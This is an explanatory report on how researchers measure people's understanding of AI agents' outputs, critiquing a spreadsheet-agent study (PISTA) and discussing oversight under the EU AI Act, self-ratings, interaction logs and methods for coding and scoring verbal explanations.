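# Measuring how well people understand an AI system's outputs with explanations, self-ratings and interaction logs

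## What it means to understand an AI system's output

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that carries out a multi-step task for a person. Suppose a financial analyst gives an agent a workbook of orders and asks for total revenue by region. A few minutes later she has a finished sheet with plausible figures, but she did not see the agent pick a column, write a formula or delete duplicate rows. The sheet will go to her manager under her name, so she has to decide whether to vouch for it.

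Her decision should depend on whether she understands what the agent did, and she can't judge that from a glance at the result. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, point out that a spreadsheet hides its logic behind a grid of values. A programmer can look at an application and its code separately, but in a spreadsheet the agent's decisions are the formulas and values in the cells, which now belong to the user.

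Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers who want to know whether people understand an AI system's output rely on indirect signs. Most of these researchers come from human–computer interaction and from explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems intelligible to the people who deal with them. Sabouri and colleagues, for instance, looked at what people could say about an AI agent's work, how they rated their own experience of it, and what they did while the agent ran.

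### The output, the model and the explanation

The analyst might understand this particular sheet, knowing that the northern total comes from a formula that adds only the rows marked "North" and so skips orders with no region filled in. She might understand the agent in general, knowing that it tends to treat blank cells as zeros. Or she might understand the AI's explanation, the note it displays about what it did. She can easily understand one of these without the others. If the note is clear but wrong, she can follow every word and still misunderstand the sheet. An engineer who helped build the agent may understand how it generally works without knowing what it did to her workbook.

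Studies often blur the difference between understanding an explanation, an output and a model. *Explainability in Focus*, a report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, includes a talk by Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth on how researchers evaluate explainable systems. Speith found nearly 250 properties proposed for measurement across 160 publications, many of which overlapped or had several names. He urged evaluators to pay more attention to what they are measuring, and gave this difference as his example.

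People may use different cognitive processes to understand a single output and a whole model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto of open problems in the field, tentatively suggests this. It links explanations of single predictions to what epistemologists call understanding-why, and global accounts of a model to a grasp of a whole subject. If the suggestion is right, a measure that works well for understanding of a model could still fail for understanding of an output, so it would have to be checked separately for outputs.

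This report is about how well people understand an AI system's outputs. Studies of people's understanding of whole models or of AI explanations are also relevant, because some of them test measures that a study of outputs would use.

People can understand an AI system's output without seeing inside the neural network. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) distinguish understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI system generates its results. Following the philosopher Emily Sullivan, they hold that people can understand the phenomenon without knowing every detail of the computation. But people do need to know what the results mean and have evidence that they are true of the phenomenon. The analyst therefore needs to know the formulas, the rows they draw on and the choices the agent made, and she needs some reason to think those choices suit her data.

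### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) offer a way to study it without settling that dispute. They propose that someone who understands an aspect of an AI system typically has certain abilities related to it, and researchers can test for those abilities.

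They sort the abilities into six clusters, using a system that ranks job applicants as their main example. A hiring manager who reads on the screen that an applicant named April ranks tenth is *recognising* what the output stands for. *Assessing* means judging accurately when something about the system is inadequate, which April would need to do to tell whether her rejection was unfair. A consultant who can say in advance that April will rank well at a certain firm is *predicting*. April is *intervening* if she adds information to her application that she knows will raise her rank. *Explaining* means giving the causes of an outcome, or describing how the system's parts work together to produce it. *Designing*, the most demanding, means being able to specify the whole system from scratch.

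For an output such as a spreadsheet or a piece of code, four abilities matter most. The analyst can explain the sheet if she can say how and why the agent arrived at the northern total. She can predict if she knows what will happen to that total when an order moves from north to south. She can find errors, which is part of assessing, if she would notice that the agent had counted some refunds as sales. She can change or extend the output, which is a kind of intervening, if she can add a fifth region without breaking the other totals. Most studies assume that participants are capable of recognising, because they select people who can already read the format. Speith and colleagues knew of no study that had tested designing.

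The clusters are roughly ordered by difficulty, but Speith and colleagues warn that a person can have a harder one without having the easier ones. Their example is someone who can explain an output but doesn't know the field well enough to tell whether it was appropriate. In the analyst's case, this would be a newcomer who describes every formula correctly but does not know that the company books refunds as negative orders. So giving a good explanation is not, by itself, evidence that a person would catch a mistake.

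Other researchers have taken up this account. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, turns it into a formal condition, on which a person understands something if and only if they have at least one of the related abilities. Taken literally, this condition is very easy to meet, since the hiring manager who can read a rank off a screen would qualify. It becomes useful once researchers specify which ability they want to measure, and in whom. Zhu and colleagues make the general point that whether understanding is adequate depends on the recipient, the object and the purpose. For example, an analyst who has to sign off a sheet mainly needs to find errors, whereas the colleague who will maintain it next year needs to be able to change it.

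A second distinction applies across these abilities. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) separates *comprehension*, or knowing that something is the case, from *enabledness*, or knowing how to do something. Both range from shallow to deep. The paper's example is a short program that prints a counting song, verse by verse, from 99 bottles down. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program repeats its lines as long as the counter is above zero. Someone with deeper comprehension also sees that the repeated lines change the counter, and that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77. Fixing the grammar takes deep enabledness, because the programmer has to rearrange the lines and combine several loops.

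People can have practical skill without much conceptual understanding, and vice versa. Native English speakers use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly, but many could not explain the rule for choosing between them. Self-taught programmers may write correct stopping conditions for a loop but struggle to justify them. Buschmeier and colleagues doubt that skill and conceptual understanding are ever fully separate, since flexible skill in new situations seems to need at least some grasp of concepts. Still, they are separate enough to cause problems for researchers who measure understanding in only one way. Asking only for explanations underestimates participants who are skilled but inarticulate. A researcher who only watches people work may overestimate those who follow a memorised recipe or put each question to a chatbot.

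Speith and colleagues answer three objections to the abilities account. One is that a person may understand but lack the ability, because explaining takes language and intervening takes some physical capacity. They largely concede this, but reply that they are offering a working conception for research, not a claim about the nature of understanding. Another is that a person may seem to have the ability without understanding, because they repeat an explanation they have just read or guess correctly when the system has only a few possible outputs. They reply that parroting doesn't count as explaining, nor a lucky guess as predicting. That seems right, but a parroted explanation can look just like a real one in a transcript. Speith and colleagues therefore rely on the design of the test to tell them apart. Researchers can ask participants to reformulate the explanation or to make predictions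 over a range of hypothetical cases.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan raises the most radical objection. She would set aside understanding and look directly at the goal it is supposed to serve, such as fairness. For the spreadsheets, that would mean counting the faulty sheets that leave the office and ignoring what the analyst understands. Speith and colleagues answer that different goals often require the same abilities, and that without an independent notion of understanding nobody can say what explanations contribute to a goal. The spreadsheet case supports them, since a count of faulty sheets cannot show whether the analyst checked the correct ones well or the agent happened to make no mistakes in them.

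### Proxies, and what to check them against

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments in which people make decisions with the help of AI, divides the choice of a measure into what to evaluate and how to evaluate it. Four terms help to distinguish these two choices.

A *proxy* is something observable that stands in for a quality nobody can observe directly, as a school grade stands in for what a pupil has learned. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the thing it is named after. It depends on the interpretation, so the same count of clicks might be a valid measure of effort and a poor one of understanding. A *criterion test* is a task with known right answers against which researchers can check a proxy. They might plant errors in the sheet and ask the analyst to find them, or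 use forward simulation, in which she predicts what the AI system will output for a new case. *Triangulation* means judging the same thing with several measures that have different weaknesses. The weaknesses must differ because three questionnaires that agree with one another may all reflect the same mistaken self-image.

This report covers three proxies for understanding. *Explanation depth* is a score for how much a participant's explanation covers, especially how and why the system produced the output. A *self-rating* is the participant's own judgement of their understanding, usually given as a level of agreement with a statement such as "I understand what the agent changed". An *interaction log* is a time-stamped record of what the participant did in the interface, including prompts, edits, clicks and acceptances.

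Explanation depth, self-ratings and interaction logs are not yet tests of ability. Explanation depth comes closest, because explaining is one of the abilities, but a long and detailed account can be false. A log shows that the analyst opened a formula, but not how she interpreted it. Speith and colleagues argue that a robust evaluation should exclude self-ratings as evidence of ability, because they cannot distinguish a sense of understanding from actual understanding. Zhu and colleagues add that answering correctly, expressing confidence or finding an explanation clear does not demonstrate understanding on its own.

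The remark about correct answers also applies to criterion tests. Speith and colleagues grant that, on a demanding philosophical view, even a good test of ability is only a fallible proxy. But unlike the three proxies, a criterion test has an answer key, which does not depend on participants' opinions of themselves or on how much their fluency impressed a rater.

In their report on the Dagstuhl seminar, Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both self-reported understanding, which is how far users believe they understand, and observed understanding, which is how accurate their understanding is. They recommend both because comparing them reveals *calibration*, the match between what people think they understand and what they can show. An over-confident analyst signs a faulty sheet without checking it, while an under-confident one rebuilds a correct sheet by hand. The seminar's participants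 expected both over-use and under-use of the system to harm the joint performance of person and machine. This recommendation doesn't really conflict with Speith and colleagues, because a self-rating is weak evidence of what people can do but fairly direct evidence of the beliefs they act on.

The seminar's definitions cover the model, its outputs and its explanations together, but a gap between a person's self-rating and test score means little unless both concern the same one of these. If the analyst rates her understanding of "the agent" as six out of seven and then fails a question about the northern total, she may be over-confident, or she may have been rating her understanding of something the question didn't test. The seminar's definition also implies that observed understanding must be measured by accuracy, so a researcher who watches somebody click through a sheet still needs correct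 answers to compare that behaviour with.

### Why it matters for oversight

Organisations often rely on a person to check an AI system's output before it takes effect. If that person does not understand the output, their approval provides little protection. Understanding alone is not enough for oversight. Zhu and colleagues also list access to evidence, authority to decide and a chance to respond as conditions, and they cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for a system they could not sufficiently control.

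The EU's AI Act includes this kind of understanding in Article 14, its rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. These systems include tools for sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. An agent that ranks job applicants in a spreadsheet would probably count as high-risk, but one that adds up revenue probably would not. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be in a position "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A separate clause covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations, so the Act also treats the output and the model as different things to understand. Other clauses cover the ability to override the output and awareness of automation bias, the tendency to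 rely too heavily on a machine's output.

These duties do not apply yet. After an amendment in 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Article 14 also contains no test of whether an overseer interprets an output correctly. Technical standards might eventually supply one, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards they are due to produce under the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

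## A study that used all three measures: the spreadsheet agent

In a study published in April 2026, Sabouri and colleagues used explanation depth, self-ratings and interaction logs to compare two spreadsheet agents. With their new agent, PISTA, participants gave fuller explanations, rated the agent's changes as easier to follow and found slightly more problems than with an ordinary agent. They completed about the same share of the work with both. The study had no criterion test, so it is harder to tell whether participants also understood the output better with PISTA.

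### How PISTA works

PISTA is an add-in for Microsoft Excel. Before designing it, the researchers had eight people use a simpler prototype for a task about restocking a food warehouse. They liked seeing the agent work in steps, but they could not ask why it had chosen one option over another, and they had to click through cells to find the formulas. Five hesitated to edit a step because they could not predict what would change later.

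Sabouri and colleagues designed PISTA around these complaints. PISTA first lists the actions it plans to take and the decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. It then works through the plan and stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each stop, a panel beside the sheet shows what the agent did and why, along with the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. An analyst who used PISTA to total revenue by region would see the formula for the northern region's total before the agent continued.

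She could then ask about the formula or correct only that step. When a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version so the user can compare the two. The panel also shows suggested questions and edits for people who don't know what to check.

The baseline was the same underlying agent with all these features removed. It changed the sheet directly and then wrote a summary of what it had done. Using the same agent keeps differences in raw capability out of the comparison. But the baseline lacked the pauses, the explanations, the formula display and the step-by-step editing, so the study can show only their combined effect.

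### Participants and tasks

Sixteen people aged 21 to 31 took part. Twelve were graduate students and the rest worked in financial analytics. Three quarters used language models often or always, though 69% said they double-checked an AI's calculations by hand.

Each person used both systems, with a different task for each. The researchers counterbalanced the tasks, varying the arrangement from person to person so that an easier task or extra practice would not favour one system. Participants first spent ten minutes learning the tool's features by planning a road trip from Los Angeles to New York.

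The tasks came from SpreadsheetBench, a collection of real questions from online Excel forums, and the researchers extended them to include both formula writing and data cleaning. One task required a cost summary, colour-coding and a formula to price orders containing several products. In the other, participants had to weight revenue by probabilities stored on another sheet, total it by priority and handle duplicates that differed only in capitalisation. Each task had five scored subtasks, and a financial analytics expert judged the two equally difficult.

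The success score measures the combined performance of the person and the agent, so it is not a criterion test of understanding, even though the subtasks had right answers. The agent may complete a subtask that the user never looks at, or a user may see exactly what is wrong but run out of time to fix it. Sabouri and colleagues also do not report how many subtasks the agent would have completed unchecked, so the score can't show how much the participants contributed.

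Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) dealt with that problem in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, an earlier study of stepwise data analysis that PISTA builds on. They altered their six tasks until the AI failed all ten trial runs, so that any success required a person to step in. But they also gave participants up to two hints per task, and participants failed only 7 of 108 attempts, too few failures to compare the systems.

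### How the researchers built each measure

After each task, the researchers asked participants to "explain what the agent did and why". Coders then marked segments of the spoken answers that fitted any of five codes. (The paper refers to four dimensions but lists five.) The examples below are invented and use the analyst's revenue sheet.

| Code | What coders marked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PROC | A step the agent took, or its outcome | "It added up the revenue for each region." |
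| MECH | How or why a change came about | "Orders with no region drop out, because the sum only takes rows marked North." |
| FORM | A specific formula or piece of logic | "It used a SUMIF." |
| ERR | Where the agent went wrong | "It counted some refunds as sales." |
| SPEC | A particular column, cell or value | "The totals are in column F." |

The explanation score was the number of coded segments, so naming a function counted as much as explaining why the blank rows drop out. None of the codes marked whether a statement was true.

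For the self-ratings, participants filled in a questionnaire about each system on a seven-point scale. It covered helpfulness, control, mental effort, finding and correcting errors, guiding and understanding the AI, and how closely the AI's approach matched their own reasoning. Some items were about the output, such as whether the person could identify the changes to formulas. Others were about the experience of using the agent, and a participant could rate those highly without claiming to understand the sheet.

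The interaction data included the number of issues that the user or the tool detected, the number of issues fixed, the number of prompts, and the use of features such as the Edit and Ask buttons. The researchers counted issues from screen recordings rather than taking the counts from an automatic log, so somebody had to decide what qualified as an issue. They list fixed issues among their measures but report no result for them.

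### What they found

The 16 participants' explanations contained an average of 4.38 coded segments with PISTA and 2.94 with the baseline (p = 0.015, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the system made no difference). With PISTA, people covered more of the agent's steps, mechanisms and formulas, while with the baseline they talked mainly about errors. This difference complicates the score, because someone who named only one serious error would score lower than someone who described four harmless steps. Participants may also have scored higher with PISTA because its panel had just shown them, step by step, a written answer to the question the researchers then asked.

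The ratings favoured PISTA more clearly. Participants found it easier to identify the agent's changes (p < 0.001), to track them and to identify changes to formulas (both p < 0.01). They also said PISTA's steps were closer to their own approach. The published ratings cover 15 of the 16 people, with no explanation for the missing one. Participants may have guessed which system the researchers had built and favoured it. *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) found in 450 interviews in Bangalore that people were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology they believed to be the interviewer's own.

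The difference was smaller in the interaction data. Sessions averaged 2.12 detected issues with PISTA and 1.75 with the baseline, or about 34 and 28 in total. The researchers report no significance test for this difference. The totals include issues that the tool detected, so PISTA could have raised the count without improving anyone's understanding.

The paper gives two different means for the number of prompts per person with PISTA, 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another, while the baseline mean is 4.00 throughout. The reported significance test goes with the lower PISTA mean. The two PISTA means differ by almost exactly one prompt, so the lower one may leave out the opening request. If so, the baseline mean should leave it out too.

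Prompts were also much shorter with PISTA, at about 13 words against 28 (p < 0.001). This difference is probably real, since a person correcting a single step has less to write when they don't have to explain which step they mean. But the reported figures are inconsistent here too. The researchers used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every prompt from one condition with every prompt from the other, so its statistic, U, can't exceed the number of pairs. Means of 3.18 and 4.00 prompts per person over 16 people imply about 51 and 64 prompts, which make 3,264 pairs, yet the reported U is 3437.5. Either the test included prompts that the means leave out, or one of the figures is wrong.

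Of PISTA's own features, branching was the most popular, used by 15 of 16 people. Ten used the step explanations and six used the display of formulas and data ranges. The panel displays formulas anyway, so it is unclear what counted as "using" one. PISTA opens a branch automatically when an edit affects later steps, so some of the branching may just reflect ordinary corrections.

Participants completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the baseline. Scores varied widely between people (the standard deviations were 0.31 and 0.40), so 16 participants were too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The large improvement in ratings came without a visible improvement in subtask completion.

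Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, found a similar pattern a few months later. They had 24 people use an Excel agent with and without a "Plan Mode", in which the agent asks clarifying questions and presents an editable plan before changing the spreadsheet. Participants preferred Plan Mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration, but the finished workbooks had much the same contents. Fourteen people praised the ability to edit or rearrange the plan, but only two edited it directly.

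Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that their tutorial for Plan Mode demonstrated its interface while the tutorial for the ordinary mode did not, which may have affected how people saw the two modes. The practice session for PISTA could have had the same effect, since most of the features it introduced were missing from the baseline.

### What the study leaves untested

The most important thing missing from the study is a criterion test. The researchers could have asked participants what would happen to a total if a certain row changed, or which rows a formula skipped. Other studies of agents have included such questions. In *AgentStepper* (2026), a study of a debugging tool, twelve computer science students answered 14 questions about a run in which a coding agent got stuck in a loop.

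*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what the PISTA study needed. Its 20 participants reviewed finished agent runs, either in an ordinary chat window or with an added diagram of the agent's steps. They then described the steps and tools the agent had used, and the researchers compared these answers with the true lists. With the diagram, people recalled 94% of the main steps, against 78% without it. They also answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, against 57%, and rated their understanding at 4.47 out of 5, against 3.88. Ratings and test scores rose together on average, which gives some support for using ratings. But this result comes from a different interface and doesn't show that the explanation scores or ratings in the PISTA study track understanding.

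It is also unclear how reliable the explanation scores are. For their early study with eight people, Sabouri and colleagues report strong agreement between two coders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For the explanation scores, they say only that raters settled disagreements by discussion, which doesn't show whether another pair of raters would have reached the same scores. They also don't say whether the raters knew which system each explanation was about. Hiding this would have been difficult, because a participant who mentions going back to a branch reveals the system.

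Kumar and colleagues show how a small study can check this. Two of them independently coded 6 of their 48 conversations, and they report a separate kappa for each coding task. It was 0.93 for extracting users' requirements, but only 0.62 for deciding whether a requirement was new, repeated or changed. The PISTA study had about 117 segments, so two people could have coded all of them independently.

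Sabouri and colleagues also compare only group averages. They do not check whether participants who gave deeper explanations also rated their understanding higher or found more issues. If half the participants had explained more with PISTA and only the other half had rated their understanding higher with it, both averages would have risen even though no one improved on both measures. The researchers had all three measures for nearly every participant, so they could have plotted one against another. With sixteen people, the plot would be rough, but it would show whether the measures plainly conflict.

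The study could not compare feature use between PISTA and the baseline, because the baseline had no branches to open and no Ask button to click. A baseline user who studied a formula by selecting its cell might have learned as much as a PISTA user who read it in the panel, but the feature counts would include only the PISTA user.

The researchers acknowledge several limitations. Their participants were mostly young, highly educated and familiar with language models, and the tasks were short and confined to financial analytics. Their evidence that people could steer the agent comes more from how capable participants felt than from how well they performed, partly because there is no established objective measure of steering. They also say that their way of dividing the work into steps still needs to be based on psychological theories of how people break down tasks.

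### The case for taking part while the agent works

Sabouri and colleagues argue from their results that meaningful oversight of agents requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work won't provide it. If oversight consists only of a final review, the reviewer has to catch every error at the end. By then, each early choice has shaped the steps after it, and an error that was easy to see in a single formula may be hidden in a total. Someone who follows along can compare each decision with what they would have done, without having to reconstruct it from the result as a reviewer does.

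The interviews fit this argument. One participant said that the walkthrough brought up a formatting decision they would not have thought to check, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result with PISTA. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of 48 people, provides some independent support. Checking an agent's work at intermediate points took less total time than checking it at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. The savings were largest when the agent made a mistake early. Some people who could check only at the end did not know which step to examine.

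But the PISTA study can't show that better review would fail, because its baseline users had only a finished sheet and a summary to review. Wu and colleagues did test a better review tool, a diagram, and it helped. Participants correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%), against 7 of 23 without it (30%). About a third of the judgements made with the diagram were still wrong, and because every run contained an error, a participant who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that improving review after the fact is the wrong approach.

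The claim that taking part leads to well-founded trust is even weaker. Sabouri and colleagues report that participants trusted PISTA more because they could inspect its reasoning, and connect this with calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the system's reliability. Yet PISTA's results were hardly more accurate than the baseline's, and one participant said that, because they trusted PISTA more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found signs of this danger in three small studies of a web-browsing agent. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent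 was right.

A third condition would separate the effect of taking part from the effect of having more information. Some participants would see PISTA's explanations and formulas only after the agent had finished, and could correct each step in the same ways. If they did as well on a criterion test as the people who followed along, the benefit would come from the information, and the analyst could do other work while the agent filled in her sheet.

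## Scoring how deep an explanation goes

To score the analyst's explanation of her revenue sheet, a researcher has to word the question, decide when to ask it, transcribe the answer, divide it into segments, code each segment, check that another coder would agree, and turn the codes into a score. A different choice at any of these steps can change who appears to understand the sheet best.

### Wording the question

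*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out the standard theory of when to trust what people say about their thinking. Under this theory, people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. They can also report some of what they attended to earlier, if it reached long-term memory and the question helps them retrieve it. They can't report what they never attended to. When asked about it anyway, people tend to infer an answer, and both they and the researcher may not realize it.

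A question can also reveal its own answer. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of finding out whether someone used a particular subgoal to solve a problem. Asking "Did you use it?" gives the weakest evidence, because anyone can say yes. Asking which subgoals they used gives stronger evidence, and the evidence is strongest when people mention the subgoal without a hint. For the revenue sheet, an analyst who is asked "Did the formula skip orders with no region?" learns that missing regions might matter. "Which orders did the formula leave out?" reveals less, and "Explain how the agent got these totals" reveals almost nothing. A researcher can ask all three, starting with the most open, but should score the answers separately.

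The question should also specify what kind of answer the researcher wants. Computing teachers have the most experience with this, because they often use "explain in plain English" tasks, in which a student reads a short piece of code and describes what it does. In *Counting the Trees in the Forest*, Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025) asked for a short, high-level description and ruled out a line-by-line one. Without such an instruction, a person who lists every step may understand the whole and simply think the researcher wanted a list.

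Speaking and typing produce different explanations. Ericsson and Simon cite evidence that people judge and censor their ideas more when they write them down. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) used an AI examiner to question 247 students about their own programs. They chose typing because it lets students organise and revise their answers and avoids having to transcribe variable names from speech. Typing is therefore better for getting people's best account, and speech for catching half-formed ideas and doubts.

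### During the task or afterwards

In a think-aloud study, people say what is going through their minds while they work. Ericsson and Simon distinguish this from explaining. When people think aloud, they say words they already have in mind or put an image into words, which may slow the work a little but should not change its course. Explaining requires them to select, infer and supply reasons, so they attend to things they might otherwise have ignored.

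Thinking aloud during a task captures more of the process than reporting afterwards. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke during the task produced more segments and revealed more about the steps of their decisions. When people report afterwards, they also forget some steps and invent others. But people thinking aloud tend to fall silent when the work gets hard, which may be when a researcher most wants to hear from them.

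When measuring understanding of an output, a better reason to ask afterwards is that the analyst may never say aloud that the totals exclude refunds, because she took it for granted. Thinking aloud shows how she checked the sheet, but only a request to explain it gives her a reason to set out what she knows. The researcher should ask immediately afterwards and probably leave the sheet open, since the analyst would have it in front of her when deciding whether to sign it off. The researcher should also hide the AI's explanation so that the analyst can't just read it out.

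After each task, Sabouri and colleagues asked participants to explain the agent's work and give reasons. That makes this a retrospective request for an explanation in Ericsson and Simon's terms, although the researchers describe it as a think-aloud prompt. The evidence that thinking aloud doesn't disturb people's thinking therefore doesn't apply to it.

### Whether people know their own reasons

The best-known objection to verbal reports is that people give reasons for their behaviour that they have no way of knowing. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which people who feared snakes heard what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds and knew they were meaningless, yet the fear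 of snakes they reported did not change. In another experiment, people shifted their opinion after writing an essay against it, then said they had held the new opinion all along.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their responses using general ideas about what plausibly causes what, rather than any memory of the process behind those responses. These explanations are sometimes right, but only because the real cause happened to be noticeable and plausible.

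Ericsson and Simon reply that these failures come from asking the wrong questions. Nisbett and Wilson themselves grant that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and the intermediate results of their thinking, which is nearly the same as what Ericsson and Simon's model says people can report. When researchers ask about such things at the time, reports match behaviour closely. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The two sides disagree partly about where the boundary lies between what people can and cannot report. Wilson's later review with Dunn, *Self-Knowledge*, still places much of perception, motor learning and personality beyond the reach of introspection.

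"Why does this total leave out some orders?" is a safer question than "Why did you trust this total?" because anyone can check the answer in the sheet. The second question is open to Nisbett and Wilson's objection that people build plausible stories about themselves. But people can build a plausible story about an agent just as easily. An analyst who never opened a formula could say that the agent added up the orders for each region, and she would be right whenever the agent did the obvious thing. A study should therefore include at least one step that a sensible person would not guess, such as the agent counting refunds as sales.

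### Cutting and coding the transcript

Michelene Chi, a psychologist who studies learning, wrote the usual guide to quantifying what people say, *Quantifying Qualitative Analyses of Verbal Data* (1997). Ericsson and Simon mainly wanted to trace how people think through a problem, whereas Chi's method is meant to find out what they know, which is closer to measuring how well they understand an AI system's outputs. Researchers divide the transcript into segments, choose a set of codes, decide what wording counts as evidence for each code, and look for patterns in the coded data. Chi also recommends repeating the analysis with larger or smaller segments.

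The size of the segments can greatly affect the score. Suppose the analyst says, "It used a SUMIF, which only takes rows marked North, so orders with no region drop out." A researcher who splits the text at full stops gets one segment, while one who splits it at clauses gets three. If the score is a count of segments, the second researcher gives her three times as many points for the same sentence. The splitting rule should be mechanical enough that two people would split the text in the same places, and the researcher should choose it before coding starts. Repeating the count with the other rule then shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of rule.

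Each code needs a definition, an example and a near miss. For a code that marks how or why a change came about, "orders with no region drop out" would be a near miss, because it gives no reason. Coders can also mark whether each segment's statement is true of the sheet and whether the same information was on the screen in words. These marks take little effort and help later. As far as the transcript allows, coders should not know which system the person used.

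### Measuring agreement between coders

If two coders often disagree about what a segment shows, the score depends on who did the coding. The simplest check is the share of segments on which they agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts that share for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two coders each decide, for the same 100 segments, whether a segment states how or why something came about.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
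|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Coder A: no | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 50 = 80 segments, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Coder A says yes to 42% of segments and coder B to 38%. If they had handed out these answers at random, both would have said yes to 0.42 × 0.38 = 0.16 of the segments and no to 0.58 × 0.62 = 0.36, so chance alone would produce an agreement of about 0.52. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

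κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

*Code Generation Based Grading* (Smith and Zilles, 2023) reproduces a common scale on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. These labels are only conventions. Reading the 20 disputed segments is more useful, since a single unclear definition may have caused all the disagreements.

Kappa can look poor when a code is rare. Suppose two coders both say yes to 2 segments and no to 90, and each alone says yes to 4 of the other 8. They agree on 92% of segments, but kappa is only about 0.29. Almost all of that agreement is on segments where neither coder found the code, and they agree on only 2 of the 10 segments where at least one did. Researchers should therefore report kappa separately for each code, along with the table of counts behind it. They should also calculate it before the coders discuss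 their differences.

High agreement between coders doesn't guarantee that a score is stable or valid. When Sarne and colleagues had their AI grader score the same 50 transcripts five more times, the scores barely changed (an intraclass correlation of 0.978, where 1 means identical scores). But students' scores from two different examinations correlated at only 0.31. The examinations covered different programs and took place about three weeks apart, so some of the difference may reflect real differences in what students understood. Still, one explanation of one output is weak evidence of a person's understanding, even if every coder scores it the same way.

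### Three ways to turn codes into a score

The researcher can count the coded segments, as Sabouri and colleagues did. Counting is quick and doesn't require deciding what a perfect answer would contain. The researcher can also compare the explanation with a reference account, a list of the points that a full and correct explanation would make. This takes more work, especially with AI agents, because an agent may build the sheet differently for each participant, and each version then needs its own list. Giving everyone the same finished output avoids this problem, but then participants can't steer the agent.

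The third method grades how well the explanation fits together. Computing educators usually adapt a scale called SOLO (Structure of Observed Learning Outcomes). *Explaining Code with a Purpose* (2024) defines four levels. A *prestructural* answer shows a serious misconception or no understanding. A *unistructural* answer shows some understanding but is incomplete. A *multistructural* answer describes all the parts correctly but doesn't connect them, and a *relational* answer states what the parts achieve together. An answer that does this and also lists the parts still counts as relational.

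These methods can rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose the agent deleted duplicate orders and then totalled revenue with a formula that matches each order's region. The reference account has three points: each order counts once, each total adds the revenue of the orders marked with that region, and orders with no region are in none of the totals. One participant says:

"It deleted the duplicate orders. Then it filled in the missing regions. It put the region names in column E. It wrote a SUMIF in column F. The SUMIF adds up the number of orders. Then it made the headers bold."

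Another says:

"It counts each order once and adds up revenue by the region written next to it, so orders with no region aren't in any total."

The first explanation has six clauses and the second has three. The first misstates two facts. The agent left the missing regions blank, and the formula adds revenue.

| Scoring method | Long explanation | Short explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of segments | 6 | 3 |
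| Points from the reference account | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Level | Prestructural | Relational |

The long explanation does better on the count but worse on the other two measures. Excluding false segments would not fix this, because the long explanation would still have four true segments to the other's three. Mentioning the bold headers adds as much to the count as mentioning the missing orders.

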